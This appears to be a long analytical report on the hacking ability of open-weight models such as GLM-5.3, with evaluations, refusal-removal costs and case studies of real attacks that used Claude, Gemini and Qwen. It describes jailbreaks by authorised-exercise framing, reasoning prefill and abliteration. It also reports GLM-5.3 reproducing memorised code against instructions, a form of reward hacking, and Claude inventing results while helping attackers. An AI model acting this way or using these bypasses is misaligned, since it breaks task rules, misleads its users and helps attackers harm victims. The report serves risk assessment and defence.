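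His point is good, and the unfinished test illustrates it better than a score would have. AISI and CAISI switch off system-level safeguards to measure the most a closed model can do, and under those conditions the closed models win easily. Customers using the public version get only what the safeguards allow, and Opus 4.7 may allow less than GLM-5.2 does when plainly asked to attack something. But an attacker can rephrase requests or use a jailbreak, and SaferAI's result doesn't measure how well Opus 4.7 would resist those methods. Some closed models are also less well guarded. According to the same article, the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

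The open models' lack of refusals means the government scores are probably a fair guide to what an attacker would get on technical tasks without altering the model. Abliteration could lower those scores slightly, since it impairs long reasoning in other models. It would make the most difference to people who tell GLM-5.2 outright that they intend to commit a crime, because the model already helps those who present the same work as a technical exercise.

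## GLM-5.3: an open model tested with and without its refusals

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026 and published the weights later that month. By the end of October, CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute had all tested its hacking ability. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 the same exploit tasks as Mythos Preview, a model it had considered too dangerous for general release, and also tested GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Anthropic's tests are the closest anyone has come to directly comparing the risk from open-weight models without safety training with the risk from closed frontier models.

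GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI attributes every improvement to post-training, the training that follows the first long phase on text and code. Z.AI writes that cyber ability developed "faster than we expected" as it did more of this training, and its launch post, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), calls the ability "emergent". The word suggests a side effect of better coding, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained the model specifically for hacking. Both can be true if Z.AI aimed for some improvement and got more than it planned. Either way, GLM-5.3 is poor evidence for AISI's suspicion that hacking skill is only a by-product of general progress.

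Z.AI says it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks without changing the base model. This also complicates the evidence from gpt-oss, whose scores barely rose after OpenAI gave it extra hacking training, which suggested that an attacker couldn't add much to a released model. Z.AI probably spent far more than any criminal could, but GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another group with a laboratory's resources could have tried the same thing. Tests of GLM-5.2 in June would not have shown how much the model could still improve.

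### Z.AI's figures and the first outside checks

KrASIA, a business news site, sets Z.AI's figures for its own model beside those for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (trigger a known flaw) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (exploit known flaws in V8) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

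The CyberGym lead means very little, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best open models from the best closed ones. The lead is about ten tasks out of 1,507, and a change of tools can move the score much further. NSFOCUS, a security company, reports that the older GLM-5.2 scores 93.63% inside the company's own agent system, though it has an interest in showing that its system helps.

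At the harder task of building exploits, Mythos 5 is well ahead even in Z.AI's own figures, and its lead grows when the models have more time. With four extra hours, GLM-5.3 finished 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 finished 66 more. Irregular had seen that Kimi K3 had a similar weakness on long tasks.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, published its own evaluation on 30 October. The evaluation also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

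In its 17 September assessment, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier across its cyber benchmarks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). CAISI had also estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking. GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on its predecessor but didn't get any closer to the frontier, because the closed models had improved too. Some of the American models in the comparison were available only to vetted users. An attacker comparing GLM-5.3 with the closed models that ordinary customers could use, with their safeguards on, might not see a lag at all.

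### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 has the kind of ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April, and that it comes without meaningful safeguards. The main evidence is from ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 did not build one for any of the 41 flaws when AISI and CAISI tested it in July.

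The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. A model doesn't do exactly the same thing on every attempt, so a repeat of the test would give somewhat different totals. If each attempt were an independent draw with the same chance of success, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far it would typically stray from its true value) would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

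or 2.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 4.6 points in either direction. The true difference could then lie anywhere between a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 and a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview.

So the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better, but the models may not be equal either. A 6-point lead would mean that Mythos Preview finishes exploits roughly one and a half times as often as GLM-5.3.

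The attempts weren't independent, though. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were presumably ten at each. Some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. A model that has the right idea for exploiting a flaw will probably succeed several times, and one that lacks a necessary technique will fail all ten times. A second try at the same flaw therefore gives less new information than a first try at a different one.

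Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per flaw, and *ρ* measures how similar the results of attempts at the same flaw are. If *ρ* is 0, they are no more similar than results for different flaws, and if it is 1, the attempts at a flaw all succeed or all fail. For example, if *ρ* is 0.5 (an illustrative value, not Anthropic's), the 410 attempts give about as much information as 75 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4.6 points to 10.8. If *ρ* is 1, the margin is 14.5 points.

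These wider margins are somewhat too large for a comparison, because both models faced the same flaws. If the set happened to contain many easy ones, that helped both models, and part of the luck cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The margin should still be wider than 4.6 points for a claim about V8 flaws in general, because the choice of 41 flaws is then a source of error. If the claim covers only these 41 flaws, the margin should be at most 4.6 points, and probably less.

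The number of successful attempts also doesn't show how many different flaws a model can exploit. Fifty successes could mean five flaws exploited every time, or 25 flaws exploited twice in ten tries. The second pattern would be more useful to an attacker who can retry in private and needs only one success per flaw. Lee and Brumley had found that Mythos Preview could fully exploit 18 of the 41 flaws. If those 18 also accounted for its 56 successes in Anthropic's test, it exploited each one in about three of every ten tries on average.

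Z.AI's 54.4% is higher than Anthropic's 12% for the same model on the same benchmark because Z.AI's figure is the progress score, which also gives credit for unfinished exploits. Kimi K3 had scored 32% on that measure without completing any exploits.

GLM-5.3 finishes some exploits, but most of its score probably comes from unfinished ones. If Z.AI's runs went like Anthropic's, complete exploits would account for about 12 of the 54 points and partial progress for the other 42. An attacker with the right skills might be able to finish some of the exploits the model started.

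On the progress score, GLM-5.3 is also close to Mythos Preview, which CAISI had earlier measured at 57.2%. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* fit these results less well, because by then Mythos Preview was five months old, Mythos 5 had replaced it, and OpenAI had started to release Astra. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the closed frontier of April on one difficult kind of target, which fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag.

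Anthropic's second comparison, on its internal Binary Exploitation benchmark, supports the same conclusion with much less data. The benchmark uses open-source projects that take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs malformed input to find crashes. To succeed, a model has to hijack the program's control flow, which means controlling which instructions the program runs next. On 100 randomly chosen tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero.

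Four successes against six is no evidence of a difference. GLM-5.3's four successes against GLM-5.2's zero are also weaker evidence than they look. If the two models were equally good and had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would get all four by chance about 6% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation given that four other models had no successes. The tasks are also more varied than ExploitBench's, so the result is some reassurance that GLM-5.3 has improved at more than V8.

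### Unknown flaws and a $20 exploit chain

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for zero-days. In one session, the model found several unknown flaws in the JavaScript engine of a popular browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer when someone opened a malicious web page. The model worked for a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Kumari reports that the team also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network-connected devices, and that it told the browser's maintainer what it had found.

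This test is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores that open models endanger even people who install updates, because no update fixes a zero-day. It is also the test the model is least likely to have passed by remembering a published answer.

However, one successful session isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The hour of attention came from a professional who could recognise a promising lead, so a beginner might have got nowhere in the same time. The exploit also isn't directly comparable with Astra's browser attack, which ran commands on the machine. That gives an attacker more than reading files does, and OpenAI's experts weren't allowed to steer Astra.

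A second experiment used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. A researcher gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two into an exploit for computers with ARM chips. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* adds that the exploit got past pointer authentication, a defence that checks whether an attacker has tampered with addresses in memory. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, and the model worked for eight hours. At Z.AI's prices, the computing cost $20.40.

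Eight hours is short compared with the patch gap for most software. A criminal who starts when a flaw becomes public could have a working exploit the next morning, before many users have restarted their browsers. The price covers one successful run on Z.AI's own service and leaves out the researcher's pay and any earlier failures. Even if the true cost were fifty times higher, it would be about $1,000, far less than the cost of the skilled labour it replaces.

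### Getting past the refusals

According to Tom's Hardware, the official version of GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do. Baptista and Chen report from the August launch that Z.AI had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Z.AI said these protections could distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs or authorised testing. However, downloaded copies of the model don't include the screening and monitoring systems.

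To test how well the refusals held when someone tried to get around them, Anthropic counted how often the model took on harmful cyber tasks.

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious request, official model | GLM-5.3 refused |
| The same kind of request, presented as an authorised security exercise | Engaged in 64% of cases |
| The tester supplied the opening of the model's own reasoning | Engaged in 92% of cases |
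| Refusals removed from the weights | Engaged in every case |
| Claude models with their safeguards on | None of the attacks succeeded |

ITmedia warns against reading the third GLM-5.3 figure as the rate at which people can bypass the official model's refusals, because each figure comes from a different test condition. A model can also engage with a request without carrying it out.

Even a 64% engagement rate, though, gives almost no protection against someone who runs the model privately. If tries are independent, getting the model to engage takes 1.6 tries on average. Each refusal delays the user by a few seconds, and the user has no account that could be suspended.

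The last row of the table deserves some caution because Anthropic tested its own product and used simple techniques. The result shows that Claude's safeguards stop the easy methods that work on GLM-5.3, but not how they would hold up against an expert. Specialists with more time have got past closed models before, as AISI did with GPT-5.5.

The comparison is also unequal, because nobody outside Anthropic can edit Claude's weights, and GLM-5.3 had no screening system around it when people ran their own copies. It is still the right comparison for judging misuse, because an attacker chooses between whole products, but it would be an unfair test of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

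Anthropic removed the refusals with abliteration, which took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour each) and cost about $4,400, or $2 an hour. Arditi and colleagues had estimated less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion, and GLM-5.3 shares its base model, so size alone would explain a cost of perhaps $50 to $60. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that the team had never used the technique before. Some of the $4,400 therefore probably paid for learning it, and a practised group might spend much less.

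Most attackers would spend nothing on altering GLM-5.3, since several developers published altered versions within days of its release. Tom's Hardware points out that they would still need the hardware to run a very large model.

Press accounts of Anthropic's results agree that the model went from refusing nearly all harmful requests to refusing very few after it was altered. But they give different refusal rates, seemingly because they summarise three standard sets of harmful requests differently. ITmedia reports that the altered model refused about 3% of requests on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Kumari gives only the first two figures and adds that the rate was above 90% before the change. Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6%, which is about the average of the three, and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

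The altered model kept nearly all its ability. Its results on science tests were about the same as the original's, and on some of the cyber tests it lost only a few per cent. If a 5% loss applied to ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would have completed 47 or 48 exploits instead of 50, a difference far too small to detect in 410 attempts. The loss is milder than *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found in smaller models. Larger models may tolerate the edit better, or Anthropic's more expensive procedure may have done less damage, but one altered model isn't enough to tell.

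Kumari describes an example in which the altered model identified a request as risky and then complied with it. This illustrates the effect of abliteration, which left the model able to assess the risk but stopped that assessment from leading to a refusal.

### Who had an interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, sells only closed models, and was considering a stock market listing when it published the report. It benefits if customers and governments see open Chinese models as dangerous. It also used the findings to argue that governments should independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic had just released new Claude models, days after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. The site also considers the abliteration result unsurprising because altered models are already common.

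Using Mythos Preview for the main comparison also suits Anthropic's argument, because GLM-5.3 would have looked clearly behind Mythos 5. There is a good reason for the choice, since Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview's abilities justified restricting access. But a reader who knows only the figures of 50 and 56 could easily conclude that open models had caught up.

Z.AI's agreement on capability offers limited reassurance because both Z.AI and Anthropic benefit from high scores. Z.AI wants customers to believe that its model is strong, and Anthropic wants the public to believe that it is dangerous. The results from CAISI and the Japanese institute matter more because neither has a product to sell, although CAISI is part of an American government that has been openly hostile to Chinese models. Anthropic says its findings broadly match CAISI's.

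The comparison of safeguards has less independent support. There is no reasonable doubt that anyone can remove the refusals from an open model, but the claim that simple attacks never work on Claude comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Kumari's account of the report includes no reply from Z.AI. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI argued at the launch that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed-model companies. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

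### Long attacks

ExploitBench stops once the model controls one program. Irregular's October test covers what comes afterwards. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Irregular ran the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 of the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which draw on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular says GLM-5.3's result is the strongest it has recorded for an open-weight model.

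In the three successful scenarios, GLM-5.3 started from a foothold in one application and used it to reach internal services. It built alternative routes through the network when it needed them and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote its own scripts and extraction tools and fixed them when they failed. GLM-5.2 lacked these skills.

Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 came out eight months later, when the best closed models had moved much further ahead. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* gives Irregular's results as nine of ten scenarios for Astra and twelve of twelve for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The sets of scenarios weren't identical, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but no plausible difference in difficulty would explain so large a gap.

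A scenario counts here if the model completes it at least once, which favours persistence over reliability. (That is presumably why OpenAI's system card gives Astra only 59% on CyScenarioBench, a figure that seems to average over attempts.)

### Memorised code

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately planted in open-source code. With help from AI agents, its researchers read transcripts of successful runs to see how the model had reached its answers. In about 80% of those runs, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory, which contributed to the result.

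A model that has seen a popular program many times in training may remember the original code. It can compare the test code with that memory, and any difference is likely to be the planted flaw. This is a legitimate way to solve the puzzle, and the test's instructions didn't forbid it. But success by this method shows recall and comparison more than the ability to find flaws in unfamiliar code.

In some runs the memory gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported something the model had already found, so the 80% doesn't mean that four out of five successes were false. To learn how many flaws the model would have found anyway, Irregular would need to repeat the test with code that no model has seen. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the memory is in the weights. Irregular has seen closed models draw on memory in the same way, so this isn't a reason to discount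 GLM-5.3 in particular.

Possible recall from training data is a reason to discount some benchmarks more than others. CyberGym is especially vulnerable because, as noze points out, its tasks come from publicly disclosed flaws going back to 2017. A model's training data may include the repaired code, the bug report or both, so Z.AI's 84.5% and the closed models' nearly identical scores could all reflect a good deal of recall. ExploitBench also uses published flaws, but most of the work of exploiting a flaw remains after it has been located. Anthropic's search for unknown browser flaws is the least affected, because no repaired versions existed to appear in the training data.

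Memorisation makes the tests less informative, but it doesn't always make the model less dangerous. Recall helps an attacker use a published flaw against an unpatched machine, and it doesn't matter to the attacker whether the model worked out the exploit or remembered how similar ones work. For zero-days in ordinary open-source software, memory can help a model understand the program, but it can't supply a version without the flaw for comparison, because the public version has the flaw too.

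In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular classes this as reward hacking, where a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule the task depended on. Irregular advises organisations to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers, and warns that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce the behaviour. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Z.AI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings.

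### Why only some testers saw refusals

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, although they explicitly called for attacks. In Anthropic's tests, it refused openly malicious requests. Both results came from the official, unaltered model, and they are compatible.

The results probably differ because of the stated purpose of the requests. Irregular gave the model a technical objective inside a simulated network, which looks like an authorised security test, whereas Anthropic's requests made the harm obvious. When Anthropic's researchers claimed to be running an authorised exercise, the model usually engaged, but it still held back in 36% of cases, perhaps because other details of the request revealed the harmful purpose.

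CAISI had found the same split in GLM-5.2. As with that model, GLM-5.3's refusals seem to depend on what users say about their intentions, and users can easily lie.

As with GLM-5.2, a skilled attacker gains less from abliteration than the 100% compliance rate suggests. Removing the refusals helps most when the attacker is too inexperienced to rephrase a request, or wants an agent to work alone for hours against a plainly real target, where a refusal partway through could stop the attack. The ability that Z.AI added in post-training gives both skilled and inexperienced attackers something new, and it was in the official download from the first day.

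## Recorded attacks: which models attackers have used

Excluding the Hugging Face breach, which no person directed, most well-documented attacks using AI have involved closed models, particularly Anthropic's Claude. The clearest case involving an open-weight model is malware from 2025 that Ukrainian investigators link to Russia. These cases don't establish which kind of model attackers prefer, because Anthropic can search its logs for misuse of Claude, but nobody can do the same for a model running on a private computer.

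### Two campaigns with Claude in 2025

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal organisations' data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) counts at least 17 potentially affected organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, helped during live break-ins and disguised malicious programs as ordinary software. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out what each victim could pay and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

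The criminal gave Claude a list of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude still made many of the decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. Anthropic found the operation on its own service and banned the accounts. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

Anthropic detected a second campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

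Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude found flaws, exploited them, tested stolen passwords, moved through networks and sorted the data it took. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from reconnaissance to attack and the final choice of data to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit.

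Anthropic based the estimate on the volume and pattern of the requests and on their speed, which reached several per second. The estimate is of Claude's share of the work, and doesn't show how much AI increased what the group achieved. If people had to do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude's output often exaggerated its results and sometimes included invented ones. The output listed passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check it.

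The operators had persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms. The volume of their activity eventually exposed them, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for.

### Claude and Gemini in 2026

Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. It includes these campaigns, which the company chose because they were notable, so they aren't a sample of typical misuse.

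| Attacker | What they got | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard | Email from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 national identity records, software for a drone's vision system | Chose each target and adjusted the automated workflows |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Over a terabyte of data from one technology company, and data on about 200 customers of another firm | Set general goals and made the ransom demands |
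| A Chinese-speaking group that included two computing students | Student data, citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, unknown flaws in a security product | Built the workflows and took a direct part in break-ins inside China |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Access to at least 14 of 42 political and related targets, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Chose the targets and published a search site for exposing people |
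| A Russian-speaking extortionist | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI company's access keys | Defined the targets for each run |

In one case, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

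Anthropic's monitoring was slower. The hacktivist operated for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use someone's paid account. One of the extortionists used a victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic banned the accounts it tied to the extortion group. Such bans protect later victims, but an attacker who needs only a few hours can do a lot of harm before being banned.

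The attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and employees who fell for phishing, but some found new ones. The Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also searched network devices and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. The hacktivist found a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it against at least four sites.

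All these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, though someone did use one of them for unauthorised distillation. This is some evidence against the fear that criminals would quickly get access to the newest closed models and use them against unprepared defenders, but it covers only the misuse that one developer noticed.

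The same finding is less reassuring about open models, because it means attackers did serious damage without the strongest AI available. Whatever version of Claude GTG-1002 used, it was older than Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. GLM-5.2 later did at least as well as Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests, so a group could probably now repeat much of the campaign privately with a downloaded model. This might take more human help, since GLM-5.2 struggles with long attacks, but GTG-1002 already had people approving each stage.

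Google has seen similar misuse of its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. It also covers PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET first identified. The program sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns instructions on where to tap or swipe. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program.

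### Malware that calls an open model

The best-documented attack with an open-weight model used malware that Ukrainian investigators call LameHug. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), by CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, reports that attackers emailed the malware to government bodies from a compromised account, posing as a ministry official. Once someone opened the attachment, the program collected details of the computer, searched common folders for documents and sent them to the attackers. CERT-UA has moderate confidence that the attackers belonged to APT28, a group controlled by the Russian special services.

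CERT-UA reports that a language model wrote some of the commands but doesn't name the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL, identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight coding models. Google considers this the first time it has seen malware query a language model during a live operation.

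People designed the program, chose the targets and wrote the fixed requests to the model. Qwen turned each request into a line of Windows commands, which the program ran without checking. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model added little. The attackers may have wanted to avoid a fixed set of commands that security software could recognise, or they may just have been experimenting.

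LameHug sent its requests to a copy of Qwen hosted through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. The host could in principle have seen the requests and cancelled the tokens, so LameHug also didn't use the feature of open models that worries people most, which is that attackers can run them privately. There is no sign that the attackers had removed the model's refusals. The requests looked like routine computer administration, and the version Google names is Alibaba's ordinary release.

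PromptLock used a local model, but it was a research prototype rather than an attack. In August 2025 ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. Two days later, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues at New York University had built it. They wanted to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack.

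According to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, the program used the smaller gpt-oss model to write scripts that searched for files, selected some to steal and acted on them. Google rates the program as experimental and lists file encryption among its functions. The prototype is evidence that an open model small enough to run on a good personal computer can write the parts of a ransomware attack, but it isn't evidence that the model could first break into a defended company. ESET's mistake also shows that counts of attacks can be unreliable, because investigators who find a malicious program can't always tell whether anyone has used it.

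Some attackers combine models from different developers. The French-speaking hacktivist had AI agents vet findings that came from several models, but Anthropic doesn't name the other models, so they may have been open or closed. Investigators haven't publicly identified GLM, Kimi or DeepSeek as the attacker's model in any of the cases described here.

### Open models exposed to the internet

*Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, is the largest attempt to observe privately run models directly. The researchers looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a user can change a setting, by accident or on purpose, and open it to everyone.

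Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

The researchers found standard "uncensored" instructions, which told the model to ignore its safety guardrails, on at least 201 computers, or about one in 870. The true number must be higher, since they could count only instructions that a computer returned when they contacted it. The method also misses abliterated models, which don't need such instructions.

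Reuters, which had exclusive early access to the study, also reported that the researchers judged that 7.5% of the system prompts they could see (standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request) could enable harm. This category is much broader than guardrail removal and includes hacking, harassment, fraud, theft of personal data, violent content and child sexual abuse material. Neither figure is an estimate of how many open models are used in cyber attacks.

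Most of the exposed models were also small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of GLM-5.2's. The leading families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. Models like these can write phishing emails and simple scripts, but there is no reason to think they could complete a long attack like the one in The Last Ones. However, nearly half the computers advertised that their models could use tools, which might let them run code or connect to other systems.

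The people running these models could themselves be victims. An outsider who finds an exposed computer can use its model for free and without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS sees this as a particular risk for spam and phishing, where criminals need large amounts of text. About a third of the computers were on home or telecom networks, which websites tend to trust, so an attacker might also use one to hide where an attack came from. The researchers measured what was exposed and don't document anyone using these computers to attack a company.

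It's hard to generalise from this sample to private use as a whole. A careful criminal would keep a model off the public internet, so the researchers would never see it. Many of the people they saw were probably hobbyists who had exposed their models by choosing the wrong setting.

### Why attacks with open models are harder to see

The developer of a hosted model can connect sessions that look harmless on their own and notice when one person targets many organisations. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody could compile such a list for people who run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware.

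The developer can also learn things the attacker didn't mean to reveal. In 2025 an Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. Google would not have seen the script if the group had used a model running on its own computer.

Published cases overstate the share of attacks that use closed models, though nobody knows by how much. They also give a skewed picture of which closed models attackers use. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts, so Claude may appear more often than models whose developers investigate less thoroughly or publish less. Every developer's count also leaves out the attackers it didn't detect.

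Investigators can correct some of this bias by starting from the attack instead of the developer's logs. If malware contacts a model while it runs, the program may contain the model's name, the address of the service and the requests it sends. Researchers identified the models behind LameHug and PromptLock this way. But if an attacker uses a model only to write the code beforehand, the finished program may not contain any link to the model.

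In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had prepared a zero-day exploit for a popular system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but required a valid password. Google warned the tool's maker, which may have stopped the attack before it began. Google had high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google believes that the criminals didn't use Gemini, but it doesn't identify the model they did use, which could have been an open model or another closed one.

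Better evidence could come from an attacker's own computer, which might contain model files and records of past sessions, or from companies that host open models, which may have useful logs. An attacker may still be wrong about which model wrote an exploit. One group that Anthropic tracks sold "discounted Claude" and secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

With so few ways to identify a private model, a lack of reports is weak evidence. Suppose that criminals carry out 100 attacks with one open model, and that each attack has a 1% chance of leading to a public report that names it. If the attacks are independent, the chance that no report appears is

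0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If each attack had a 10% chance of being identified, the chance that none would be is about 1 in 38,000. These numbers are illustrations, and the real chance of identification is unknown. The absence of a published attack using GLM or Kimi therefore doesn't show whether such attacks are common, rare or nonexistent. There has also been little time for cases to emerge. The weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 became public only in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of GTG-1002.

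Attackers' efforts to get into closed models are more informative than the lack of reports about open ones. Criminals steal and resell keys for Claude, and one of the Russian-speaking attackers tried its method on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and every attempt failed. Few people would go to that trouble if a free download met all their needs. But a stolen key also gives the thief computing power at someone else's expense, while the largest open models need costly hardware, so some of the demand may be for cheap computing rather than for abilities that open models lack.

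## October 2026: from exploits to damage, and the dispute over open models

Nobody has published a case of an attacker using GLM-5.3, but in October 2026 Epoch AI tested what such an attacker could do. The model built working attacks on six successive releases of Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. In the same month, researchers disclosed a series of serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, and many security firms saw a surge in break-ins. People began calling the month "Black October". Closed models found the best-known of the disclosed flaws, but it is much less clear which models, if any, the attackers used.

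### Six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before it releases the version that contains them. It describes these changes as ordinary improvements, but an attacker who recognises one as a security fix can exploit the flaw in the version people are still using. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this by itself.

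*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that, for each release, the researchers gave the model that version of the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the release day. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't reached the stable version, then let it work without help for up to 48 hours. It had to recognise the security fixes among the other code changes, choose which flaws to use and get past the browser's defences. It produced a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

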